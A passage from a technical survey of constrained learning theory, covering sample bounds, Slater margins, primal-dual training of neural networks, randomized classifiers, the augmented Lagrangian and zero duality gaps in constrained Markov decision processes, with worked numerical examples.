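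In these bounds, every state also counts separately toward S. If the state of a conversation is its full text, even ten-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words give 10⁴⁰ possible states. S is therefore so large for a language model that these bounds are as uninformative as the PACC bound, where the VC dimension causes the same problem.

It is less clear how many more samples additional constraints require. With ten constraints instead of one, the bounds of Buckley and colleagues grow tenfold for relaxed feasibility and a thousandfold for strict feasibility. Part of this growth comes from their proof, which covers all combinations of multipliers on a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so its logarithm, which enters the bound, grows linearly. These are upper bounds, and a different analysis might lower them.

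### Tightening the threshold

For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues loosen the threshold in the estimated problem by 3ε/8. As in the two-model example, this keeps the best policy for the true problem feasible in the estimated one. Estimation errors can add another 3ε/8 to the violation and imperfect optimization can add ε/4, for a total of ε.

For strict feasibility, the threshold has to move the other way, from b to b − Δ, so that a policy that meets the tightened limit in the estimated problem also meets the original limit in reality. This reduces the reward, because the best policy may no longer qualify. The Slater margin determines by how much. Suppose a safe policy has an expected cost of b − ζ, and the agent follows it in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. The expected cost is then at most

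$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)b+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}(b-\zeta)=b-\Delta.$$

Total reward lies between 0 and H, so this mixture loses at most HΔ/ζ compared with the best policy. To keep the loss below ε/2, Liu and colleagues set

$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

For H = 100, ζ = 1 and ε = 1, the threshold moves by only 0.005, on a scale where an episode can cost up to 100. The agent must therefore know expected costs to within about 0.005. After K episodes, the error is roughly $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, and bringing it below Δ requires

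$$K\ge\frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2}=\frac{4\,SAH^5}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is the bound for strict feasibility, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The extra factor of H²/ζ² comes entirely from having to estimate costs much more precisely than rewards.

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions, where b is the cost limit. One action has a reward of H and a cost of b + ζ. The other has no reward and a cost of b − ζ. The best policy takes each half the time, which for H = 100 gives a reward of 50. If ζ = 1 and the learner overestimates the cost of the safer action by 0.1, it takes that action about 52.6% of the time and the reward drops to 47.4. If ζ is only 0.1, the same error makes the safer action appear to just meet the limit, so the learner takes it every time and gets no reward. If ζ = 1 and the learner instead underestimates the safer action's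 cost by 0.1, the policy exceeds the limit by about 0.048.

No algorithm can avoid this sample requirement in general. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of CMDPs that differ in a single transition probability. Their expected costs are almost the same, but their best achievable rewards differ noticeably, so an algorithm must detect the small difference in transition probability to be both near-optimal and strictly feasible. The resulting lower bound matches their upper bound for strict feasibility up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues point out that the lower bound also applies to online learning, because an online algorithm can be run on a simulator.

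The PACC theorem concerns a single model, but all the CMDP bounds in the table concern a mixture policy, so "no violation" in those bounds applies only to the average over the mixture. The mixture of Liu and colleagues even includes policies from the earliest episodes, when the agent knew little about its environment. Strict feasibility also does not make the learning phase safe, because Liu and colleagues' measure of total violation lets episodes with low expected cost offset those with high expected cost.

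### Why the Slater margin is usually unknown

The strict method needs ζ to choose Δ and to cap the multiplier. But ζ depends on the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve, and finding that cost means solving a decision problem with unknown transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes ζ as an input.

If the developer assumes a margin smaller than the true one, the guarantee still holds but requires more data. Assuming half the true margin, for example, requires four times as many episodes. If the assumed margin is too large, the tightening may reduce reward much more than intended. The upper limit on the multiplier may also be too low, in which case the proof no longer rules out a violation.

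A policy known to be safe gives a usable lower bound on ζ, because ζ is at least that policy's slack. For example, an assistant that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero if the scorer treats refusals as harmless, so ζ equals the threshold. A robot or a medical system may have no such option, since doing nothing can also cause harm.

Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate the margin when a simulator is available. The procedure starts with the largest possible value as a guess and halves it repeatedly. Each time, it draws enough samples to estimate the lowest achievable cost to within the current guess. It stops when the estimated slack is at least nine times the guess. With high probability, the result is within 20% of ζ, and the total number of samples is about

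$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is no more than strict learning itself requires. However, the developer cannot say in advance how long the procedure will take, and if the true margin is zero, it will not stop.

### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

In the definition of Chamon and Ribeiro, the same sample size must work for every distribution. In August 2026, Rahimi and colleagues argued that this is the wrong standard for constrained learning. They propose universal PACC learnability, in which the guarantee begins at a sample size

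$$\tilde n(\varepsilon,\delta,\mathcal D_0,\dots,\mathcal D_m)$$

that may depend on the data distributions $\mathcal D_0,\dots,\mathcal D_m$ as well as on ε and δ. The learning algorithm still uses only the data.

One of their arguments is that if the required sample size depends on the Slater margin, it also depends on the distribution. For example, suppose the safest model has a harm rate of 0.2% and the threshold is 1%. On 1,000 prompts, the chance that this model fails the sample constraint is less than one in 100,000. If its harm rate is 0.9% instead, the chance is about 29%, and when it fails, the sample problem may have no feasible solution. Knowing the model class and the tolerance is not enough to tell which case applies.

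Rahimi and colleagues also apply this argument to earlier PACC guarantees. It holds for strict feasibility, where ζ appears in the lower bound, and for methods based on the dual problem, whose guarantees assume some slack. It does not hold for relaxed feasibility, because with a loosened threshold, a class of finite VC dimension has one sample size that works for every distribution on which the constraints can be met, even without slack. The relaxed CMDP bounds do not contain ζ either.

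Their other argument applies even without constraints. They study kernel classes, families of functions rich enough to approximate essentially any function, and prove that no sample size works for all distributions. Intuitively, if a developer collects N examples, the distribution could still be spread evenly over 100N inputs with arbitrary labels. The sample then covers at most 1% of the inputs, and because the class can fit any labels on the rest, the sample gives no basis for predicting them.

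A neural network of fixed size usually has a finite VC dimension, so this second argument does not rule out a general sample size for it. But for a large network, the known general bound is far too big to use. Under a universal guarantee, the required sample size may be much smaller, but the developer cannot calculate it without knowing something about the distribution. The developer therefore knows that enough data will produce a near-optimal and approximately feasible model, but not whether the data already collected is enough.

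## Solving the dual problem for neural networks

The sample bounds for PACC learning assume that the learner can find the best model that meets the constraints on the sample. For a neural network, no known method does this reliably. The loss and the constraints are nonconvex functions of the parameters, and even finding a network that meets the constraints can be hard. Developers therefore usually solve the dual problem, which only requires ordinary training on a weighted loss. Under fairly mild conditions this gives good multipliers, but the resulting network may still violate the constraints.

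### The primal-dual algorithm

Chamon and Ribeiro's algorithm alternates between the network and the multipliers in the usual way. Each round trains the network until the Lagrangian on the sample is within ρ of its minimum, then updates the multipliers with step size η.

Finding the multipliers is easy because the Lagrangian is linear in them for any fixed network, so its minimum over all networks is a concave function of the multipliers, however complicated the network is. The difficulty is all in training the network to minimize the Lagrangian. Chamon and Ribeiro assume an oracle that always gets within ρ of the minimum, and they justify this by the success of gradient descent in training networks. A developer cannot check this assumption, because nobody knows the lowest possible value of the Lagrangian for a large network.

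Training to convergence in every round also takes a lot of computation. In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro instead updated the multipliers after each pass through the data, and they acknowledge that their convergence theorem does not cover this version.

### What the near-PACC theorems guarantee

The theorems compare the network with the best function in a larger, convex class, such as all continuous functions. They assume the following:

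- Each loss is bounded, convex in the model's output, and changes by at most M per unit of change in the output. The objective's loss is also strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.
- For every function in the larger class, some network stays within ν of it at every input. If all constraints are averages, closeness on average is enough.
- The network class has a finite VC dimension.
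- Some network meets the constraints with room to spare even after each threshold drops by Mν, and every possible sample allows some network to meet the sample constraints strictly.

Convexity in the output is a much weaker condition than convexity in the parameters. Squared error satisfies it for any network.

Under these assumptions, Chamon and Ribeiro's second theorem makes the sampled dual problem a near-PACC learner. With about as much data as PACC learning needs, its solution should violate each constraint by at most ε and have a loss at most ε + ε₀ above the optimum of the larger class, where

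$$\varepsilon_0=(1+\Lambda)\,M\nu$$

and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the tightened thresholds. Replacing the ideal function with a nearby network changes each loss by at most Mν. A multiplier measures how much the best achievable loss changes per unit of change in the threshold, so errors in the constraints count Λ times.

Λ can be large when the safety limit is strict. Chamon and colleagues bound it by the range of the loss divided by the available slack. Suppose the assistant's loss lies between 0 and 1, its limit is 1%, the safest model has a harm rate of 0.2%, and Mν is 0.001. The tightened threshold leaves a slack of 0.007, so Λ can be as high as 143 and ε₀ as high as 0.144. An approximation error of a tenth of a percentage point could therefore raise the loss by 14% of its range. A developer can get approximate multipliers from the training run, but usually has no way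 to compute ν.

Their third theorem concerns the algorithm itself. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/β, the final network and multipliers satisfy

$$P^\star-\rho-\beta-\eta S-\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat L(\theta_T,\lambda_T)\;\le\;P^\star+\rho+\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon,$$

where S depends on the range of the losses. This result covers the last network and not an average over training, which makes it look like a guarantee for the model a developer would deploy. But it bounds only the value of the Lagrangian, in which a low loss can offset a large violation. Chamon and colleagues are explicit about this for their own version of the theorem, which, they write, does not establish that the final model is near-optimal or even approximately feasible.

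The final model often does well in experiments. Chamon and Ribeiro's income classifier, for example, became insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test set. They point out that hiding gender during training can achieve much the same in such a simple case. But the multipliers also indicated for whom the limit was hardest to meet. Non-white people, people born outside the US and married people were clearly overrepresented among the fifth of people with the largest multipliers.

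### Losses that are not convex

Many requirements involve yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a classifier flags a person, and their losses are not convex even in the model's output. Chamon and colleagues extended the theory to nonconvex losses by combining models across inputs.

Suppose model A refuses every prompt and has a harm rate of 0 and a helpfulness loss of 1. Model B answers every prompt and has a harm rate of 3% and a loss of 0.1. A third model could use B on a suitable third of the prompts and A on the rest, for a harm rate of 1% and a loss of 0.7, which is a point on the line between A and B. If this is possible for every pair of models and every proportion, the attainable combinations of loss and harm form a convex set, even if the individual losses are not convex. The standard duality argument needs only this convexity, so the duality gap is zero.

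Two conditions make such splits possible. The class must be decomposable, meaning that using one of its functions on some inputs and another on the rest always gives a function in the class. The distribution must have no point masses, meaning no single input with positive probability. If one prompt made up half the traffic, for example, the split would have to put that whole half on one side. Under these conditions, a theorem of Lyapunov ensures that some split gives the right proportions for all losses at once.

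Neither condition fits a language model exactly. There are only countably many possible prompts, so any distribution over them consists of point masses. These point masses should matter little if every prompt is rare. They also matter less for a model that samples its answers at random, because its expected harm is linear in the answer probabilities and therefore already convex.

Decomposability is the bigger problem, because the combined models can switch abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Rahimi and colleagues note that classes with finitely many parameters, and classes of smooth functions, are not decomposable. Chamon and colleagues therefore require decomposability only of the closed convex hull of the network class, the set of all weighted averages of networks and their limits. The distance ν from this hull to the networks enters the bound as before. Their theorem still requires losses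 that change gradually with the output, so it does not cover yes-or-no counts.

They tested the method on the COMPAS dataset, which records people's characteristics, past offences and whether they reoffended. The constraint limited the rate at which a classifier predicted reoffending in each racial group to one percentage point above the overall rate. During training, a smooth function replaced the yes-or-no prediction. Without the constraint, the classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-Americans in the test set, against 38.4% of people overall. The constraint reduced this difference from 13.8 points to 1.5 with almost no loss of accuracy, though 1.5 points is still half a point over the limit.

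### Why good multipliers may not give a feasible model

At the optimal multipliers, several networks may minimize the Lagrangian equally well. Optimality ensures only that some weighted average of their violations is zero or negative for every constraint, so any single network may still violate a constraint.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model has two adjustable quantities between −1 and 1: its caution w, and a tilt u that shifts harm from one group of users to another. Its loss is (1 + w)² + u², and the violations for the two groups are u − w and −u − w. The best function has u = w = 0, no violation, and a loss of 1. Now suppose the network class cannot represent models with |u| below 0.1 and |w| below 0.2. The optimal multipliers are 1 and 1, where the Lagrangian simplifies to

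$$1+u^2+w^2.$$

Exactly two of the available networks minimize it, u = 0.1 and u = −0.1, both with w = 0. Each violates the limit for one group by 0.1 and satisfies it for the other by a margin of 0.1. The best feasible networks have w = 0.1 and a loss of 1.22, but the algorithm never returns them at these multipliers.

The algorithm also doesn't settle on one network. After it trains the network with u = 0.1, the first group's multiplier rises and the second's falls, so the next round gives u = −0.1, and the multipliers move back. A smaller step size makes the multipliers swing less, but the networks keep alternating, and each violates one limit by 0.1.

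The example also contradicts part of the near-PACC theorems. Chamon and Ribeiro, and Chamon and colleagues in an extension of that result, claim that some minimizer is feasible up to sampling error. This holds with one constraint, because numbers that are all positive cannot average zero or less, but it can fail with two. The example satisfies the assumptions of both theorems: the losses are convex, M is about 4.5, ν is 0.1, and the most cautious model has a slack of 1, which is more than Mν. The losses do not depend on the data, so there is no sampling error, yet every minimizer violates a limit by 0.1. So with several constraints, the approximation error can affect feasibility as well as the objective. Even with one constraint, the theorems do not guarantee that training returns the feasible minimizer.

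The same difficulty arises for policies. For supervised learning, there are four main ways of dealing with it.

### Randomized classifiers

One solution is to use the average itself. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) look for a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single classifier. For each prediction, the system draws a classifier at random from this distribution and uses its answer. Expected error and expected violation are both linear in the probabilities, so the duality gap is zero for any class of classifiers, without requiring convex losses or a rich network class.

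Their algorithm treats the Lagrangian as a game. One player raises the multipliers on violated constraints, within a cap on their total. The other responds with the best classifier for those multipliers, which it finds by solving a classification problem that weights some mistakes more than others. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance by deviating from its average play, and it outputs an equal mixture of all the classifiers from the run. In the two-group example, an equal mixture of u = 0.1 and u = −0.1 has an expected violation of zero for both groups and a loss of 1.01, which is lower than the loss of any single feasible network.

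This requires storing every classifier from training, which is impractical for large networks. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number to at most m + 1 for m constraints. Choosing the best weights for the stored classifiers is a linear program, which has a solution with at most m + 1 nonzero weights. The paper also offers a version that returns a single classifier, but without guarantees.

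The main assumption is again a near-perfect training oracle. An oracle failure would be easier to detect here, since a developer can measure the violations of all the stored classifiers and average them. The drawback is that even when the guarantee holds, the same person could get a different decision on a second try. The guarantee also depends on the system drawing a new network for each prediction. If the developer draws one network and deploys it for everyone, one group in the example faces a violation of 0.1 every time.

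### A bound for every minimizer

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, bound the violation of every network that minimizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. Strong convexity gives the ideal problem exactly one minimizer. If the network class is rich, its own minimizers must have nearly the same constraint values as that function, which is feasible. For m constraints, the difference is at most

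$$M\big[1+\kappa_1\kappa_0(1+\Delta)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu}{\mu_0}\,(1+\|\lambda_p^\star\|_1)},$$

where μ₀ is the strong convexity of the objective, κ₀ and κ₁ measure how well-conditioned the objective and the constraints are, $\|\lambda_p^\star\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the network problem, and Δ is the larger of this sum and its counterpart for the ideal problem.

The bound shrinks only with the square root of ν, so reducing it tenfold requires a hundredfold better approximation. The constants can also be large. In the two-group example, the formula gives about 77, although the actual violation is 0.1 and no model in the class can have a violation above 2. The class would have to approximate the ideal functions about 1,500 times better before the bound fell below 2 and excluded any possible violation. The bound is therefore mainly useful as a qualitative result, showing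 that the violation goes to zero as the network class becomes richer.

A developer can choose losses that are smooth and strongly convex, but the other conditions concern objects that nobody observes. The constraints must not be redundant at the ideal solution, meaning that no constraint's gradient there is a combination of the others. Some function in the ideal class must also have more slack than the Lagrangian minimizers. Elenter and colleagues concede that non-redundancy is hard to verify and that the exact value of ν is generally hard to determine. The bound also leaves out sampling error.

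They extend it to training with an imperfect oracle and noisy measurements of the violations, which adds more error terms. That result applies to the round whose multipliers give the highest value of the dual function, which is not necessarily the last.

In their experiments on COMPAS, the constraints limited how much a small network's predictions could change with a person's race or gender. After accuracy had levelled off, all but one of the constraints were each violated in 30–45% of the iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would most likely have produced a network that violated a constraint. But the violations were small, and the last network was about as accurate and as close to meeting the constraints as a random mixture of networks from the run, which shows why developers often ignore the problem. Increasing the model's capacity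 reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten, as the theory predicts.

### The augmented Lagrangian

A different approach is to change the Lagrangian so that it favours feasible networks directly. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, add a squared term. For one constraint with violation v, a negative v meaning slack, the function to minimize is

$$R_0+\lambda v+\alpha v^2\quad\text{if } v\ge-\frac{\lambda}{2\alpha},\qquad R_0-\frac{\lambda^2}{4\alpha}\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

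The second case keeps the squared term from penalizing a model for having plenty of slack.

The squared term can close a duality gap. For example, if the problem is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2, the ordinary Lagrangian leaves a gap of 0.366. With λ = 0.577 and α = 3, the augmented function is lowest at the best feasible point, π/6, with the correct value of 0.866. This fails if α is too small. At α = 2, the function is lower at π/2 than at π/6, although sin x is twice the limit there.

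Boero and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero under conditions that do not require convex losses or a rich network class. Their learning guarantee contains no ε₀, so it is PACC rather than near-PACC. The guarantee is relative to the best feasible network, rather than the best function in a larger class as in Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem, so a poor network class can still perform badly. They also prove that the networks from successive rounds approach feasibility on the sample without averaging, but this result holds only in the limit, gives no rate, and requires the training error in each round to go to zero.

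The conditions on the network are demanding. The set of nearly feasible networks with low loss must be closed and bounded in parameter space. At the solution, the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, and the Lagrangian must curve strictly upward in every direction that the constraints allow. Boero and colleagues describe the conditions at the solution as "less transparent" than the others but typical in optimization. The curvature condition is doubtful for large networks, because their parameters can often change in some directions without affecting the outputs, and the Lagrangian is flat along those directions. A developer could test the trained network for flat directions, but finding one would mean that the theorem does not apply.

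On COMPAS, the augmented method gave much steadier multipliers than the ordinary one. The share of predictions that changed with a person's gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. A random mixture of networks from the ordinary method did about as well as the last network from the augmented method, which suggests that the augmented method's main benefit is that it avoids storing several networks. These results come from a small classification problem on one dataset, so they are weak evidence about large models.

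### The closure-realization gap

Rahimi and colleagues study how large the remaining violation can be when the model class is as rich as possible. They again use kernel classes, and let the learner search a larger part of the class as the amount of data grows. The approximation error then disappears, and the learner can estimate the optimal value to any accuracy with enough data, but the violation of the returned model may not go to zero.

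Its limit depends on what they call the closure-realization gap. Let G be the set of averaged violation vectors that are consistent with the optimal multipliers, and V the set of violation vectors that individual minimizers actually have. The gap is

$$\varepsilon_\infty^\star=\sup_{g\in G}\ \inf_{v\in V}\ \max_i|g_i-v_i|,$$

the largest distance from an averaged vector to the nearest one that a single model achieves. If there are several sets of optimal multipliers, the bound uses the worst of them. In the two-group example, V contains (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and G is the line segment between them. The midpoint (0, 0) is 0.1 away from both, so the same formula gives 0.1, exactly the violation of each network.

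With high probability and enough data, each violation is at most the gap plus ε. The loss can also exceed the optimum by the gap times a factor that grows as the Slater margin shrinks. When the gap is zero, the guarantee is fully PACC. The gap is zero if all minimizers have the same violations, as they do, for example, when almost every input has a unique best output once the multipliers are fixed.

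Rahimi and colleagues show that a rich class does not ensure this. They construct a problem in which the gap is 1/4 even with a Gaussian kernel, a standard choice that can approximate essentially any function. Two kinds of model minimize the Lagrangian equally well, and the learner may return the infeasible kind, which violates the constraint by exactly 1/4 in the limit. A learner whose search expands faster could reduce the violation by approximating a model that combines the two kinds across inputs, but Rahimi and colleagues do not work out when this happens.

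The result also needs a recovery condition, which requires the minimizers on the sample to approach the minimizers for the true distribution as the data grows. Rahimi and colleagues say this is the only assumption that does not follow from the structure of the losses, the kernel and the sampling. Their test for it applies only when the minimizer is unique, which makes the gap zero. They have no general test for problems with a positive gap, and had to verify their example by hand.

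A developer cannot compute the gap either, since it depends on the true distribution and on all the minimizers. They can partially check for one by training several networks from different starting points with the same multipliers. If the networks reach nearly the same Lagrangian value but have clearly different constraint violations, the multipliers do not determine whether the result is feasible. If the violations are also similar, the gap may be zero, or gradient descent may have found the same kind of minimizer each time.

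## Zero duality gap in constrained Markov decision processes

Each decision an agent makes affects which decisions it faces later, so expected reward and cost are nonconvex functions of its policy. Nonconvexity can create a duality gap, but Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) if the agent may use any randomized policy. Their proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure instead of its action probabilities. The theorem shows only that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, so a policy that training finds at the optimal multiplier may still violate the constraint.

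### From policies to occupancy measures

Suppose an agent in an undiscounted problem can stop or continue in the first state and, if it continues, has the same choice in a second state. It earns a reward of 1 for continuing twice and 0 otherwise. If it continues with probability x in the first state and y in the second, its expected reward is xy.

This function is neither concave nor convex. It is not concave because the policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) have expected rewards of 0 and 1, which average ½, but the policy halfway between them, (½, ½), has an expected reward of only ¼. It is not convex because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an expected reward of 0, and (½, ½) is also halfway between them. If continuing twice were a harm whose probability could be at most 0.2, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both be feasible, but (½, ½) would not.

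Averaging the occupancy measures avoids this problem. Half the occupancy measure of (0, 0) plus half that of (1, 1) describes an agent that continues in the first state half the time. It always continues in the second state, because only (1, 1) ever gets there. This is the single policy (½, 1), and its expected reward is ½, exactly the average of 0 and 1. In general, the policy with occupancy measure ν is

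$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')},$$

so each of the averaged policies counts in a state in proportion to how often it gets there.

With finitely many states and actions, a nonnegative ν is an occupancy measure exactly when

$$\sum_a\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,$$

where P gives the transition probabilities. The share of time in a state must equal the share from starting there plus the share from arriving there. These equations are linear in ν, and so are the expected reward and cost:

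$$V_r=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad V_c=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The CMDP is therefore a linear program, since it maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programs with a finite optimum have no duality gap, so there is no gap in the finite case. Altman proved in 1998 that, under suitable conditions, there is also no gap between the corresponding linear programs for countably many states. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves the finite case in a few lines and calls it standard. The proof by Paternain and colleagues also covers continuous states and actions.

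If the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states, a developer can solve the linear program directly. But the program has a variable for every state-action pair, which is far too many for a robot that takes in camera images or an assistant that converses with users. The dual problem has only one variable per constraint. For fixed multipliers, maximizing the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is r minus the weighted costs.

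### Why the gap is zero

The proof uses the perturbation function, which gives the best achievable reward when the cost limit changes from b to b + ξ:

$$P(\xi)=\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b+\xi.$$

P(0) is the constrained optimum $P^\star$. The main step is to show that this function is concave. Take two changes to the limit, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for them. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so for any μ between 0 and 1, some policy has the occupancy measure $\mu\nu_1+(1-\mu)\nu_2$. By linearity, its cost is at most $b+\mu\xi_1+(1-\mu)\xi_2$ and its reward is $\mu P(\xi_1)+(1-\mu)P(\xi_2)$. The best policy for this intermediate limit does at least as well, so

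$$P(\mu\xi_1+(1-\mu)\xi_2)\ge\mu P(\xi_1)+(1-\mu)P(\xi_2).$$

Paternain and colleagues assume bounded rewards so that they can write the values as linear functions of ν. For continuous spaces, they rely on a 1988 theorem by Vivek Borkar to show that the set of occupancy measures is convex.

They then cite a general result that a concave perturbation function and a positive Slater margin imply strong duality. The reason is geometric. At any interior point of a concave curve, some straight line touches the curve and lies on or above it everywhere. The Slater margin makes ξ = 0 an interior point, because somewhat tighter limits are still feasible. If $\lambda^\star$ is the slope of the line at that point, then $P(\xi)\le P^\star+\lambda^\star\xi$ for every ξ. A policy with cost $V_c^\pi$ is feasible for the limit with $\xi=V_c^\pi-b$, so

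$$V_r^\pi\le P(V_c^\pi-b)\le P^\star+\lambda^\star(V_c^\pi-b).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $V_r^\pi-\lambda^\star(V_c^\pi-b)\le P^\star$ for every policy. The left side is the Lagrangian, so the dual value is at most $P^\star$. It is also at least $P^\star$, so the two are equal.

The same inequality limits the size of the multiplier. For a policy $\bar\pi$ with slack ζ, it gives

$$\lambda^\star\le\frac{P^\star-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta},$$

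a bound that Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, also use. If the safe policy gives up 50 units of reward and has a slack of 10, the multiplier is at most 5. In a finite CMDP the gap is zero even without a Slater margin, but then this bound on the multiplier is not available.

The proof covers discounted totals. For long-run averages per step, policies that depend only on the current state may not achieve every solution of the linear program, so the argument needs an extra step. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) supplies that step for problems in which the agent can reach any state from any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good.

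### Why the optimal multiplier may not give the optimal policy

As the earlier two-state example showed, the optimal multiplier may not single out the best policy even when the duality gap is zero. A problem with one state and one decision is enough to show why. A risky action has a reward and cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and cost are both p, so the best policy has p = 0.3 and a reward of 0.3. The Lagrangian is

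$$L(p,\lambda)=p-\lambda(p-0.3)=p(1-\lambda)+0.3\lambda.$$

For λ below 1, the Lagrangian is largest at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.7λ. For λ above 1, it is largest at p = 0, where it equals 0.3λ. The dual function is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3, so there is no duality gap. But at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 0.3 for every p, so the policy that always takes the risky action maximizes it just as the best policy does, even though its cost exceeds the limit by 0.7.

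A developer could therefore solve the dual problem exactly, train a policy perfectly at the optimal multiplier, and still get the largest possible violation. Lu and colleagues point out that the dual function is not differentiable where the Lagrangian has several maximizers. In this example, its slope jumps from −0.7 to 0.3 at λ = 1, so multiplier updates can keep switching the policy between p = 1 and p = 0.

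Such ties are common in CMDPs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that a decision problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, and maximizing the Lagrangian at fixed multipliers is such a problem. If only a randomized policy is optimal for the constrained problem, the deterministic maximizer must either violate a constraint or collect less reward than the optimum. In their example, an agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and as much time as possible in the third. At the optimal multipliers, all three places contribute equally to the Lagrangian, so every policy maximizes it, including one that stays in a single place forever.

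A zero duality gap does not guarantee that solving the dual problem yields an optimal policy. Every optimal policy maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but a policy that maximizes it need not be optimal. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues wrote that solving the dual problem yields the solution of the constrained problem. Two years later, the same four researchers used the three-place example to show that dual methods do not generally converge to an optimal policy. The mistake persists in applied work. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025), for instance, infers "convergence to the optimal solution" from a duality gap of approximately zero.

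A zero gap is still useful for judging how close a policy known to be feasible is to optimal. In the one-state problem, suppose training produces p = 0.25, which meets the limit and earns 0.25. The dual value of 0.3 is an upper bound on what any feasible policy can earn, so this policy is at most 0.05 below the optimum. With a positive duality gap, even the best multiplier would give a bound above the optimum. The check requires the true maximum of the Lagrangian, because a training run that stops short of it may give a value too low to be an upper bound.

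### Conditions on costs, policies and optimization

The theorem applies to expected costs. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use it for a stricter requirement, that an agent stay in a safe region with probability at least 1 − δ. They replace this chance constraint with a tightened limit of $\gamma^T\delta$ on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, which ensures the required safety through step T. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 0.0037 for T = 100, but about 0.0000004 for T = 1,000. The zero-gap theorem applies to this substitute problem only if some policy is even safer than the limit requires.

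The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a duality gap can reappear when a policy must satisfy the constraint under a range of possible dynamics. Computing the dual value exactly requires exact expected rewards and costs, and a global maximum of the Lagrangian for each multiplier. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that this maximization is intractable for general policies. Like the supervised methods, their algorithm relies on a near-perfect training oracle.

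A zero duality gap also requires that the agent be allowed to randomize. If only p = 0 and p = 1 are available in the one-state problem, the best feasible policy earns zero reward. The dual value is still 0.3, because the Lagrangian has a maximum at p = 0 or p = 1 even when the agent can randomize. The duality gap is therefore 0.3, which is the entire reward the best randomized policy would earn.

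This matters because developers often prefer deterministic policies in safety-critical systems. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, so with one constraint the agent has to randomize in at most one state, between two actions. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the constraint is a limit on expected cost, whereas linear programming finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time.

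In continuous spaces, the environment can supply the randomness. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap is zero for deterministic policies if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. For example, suppose the state in the one-state problem also included a sensor reading uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A deterministic policy could then meet the limit exactly by taking the risky action whenever the reading is below 0.3. Rozada and colleagues consider the condition mild for physical systems, where random disturbances are common. Their result has the same limitation as the original theorem, because the optimal multiplier may still have several maximizers.

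### Policies represented by a neural network

A neural network can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues call a class of networks ε-universal if, for every policy π, some network policy $\pi_\theta$ satisfies

$$\max_s\int|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)|\,da\le\varepsilon.$$

The maximum is over all states, so the approximation has to be good even in states that the agent rarely visits. Small errors can also accumulate, because a different action leads to different later states. Let Δ be the total difference between the two occupancy measures. A difference in action probabilities adds at most ε, and earlier differences carry over with a factor of γ, so

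$$\Delta\le\varepsilon+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the reward per step is at most B₀ in absolute value and each cost is at most B, the weighted reward in the Lagrangian changes by at most $(B_0+\|\lambda\|_1B)\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on average per step. Here $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers. Paternain and colleagues state their theorem with this expression:

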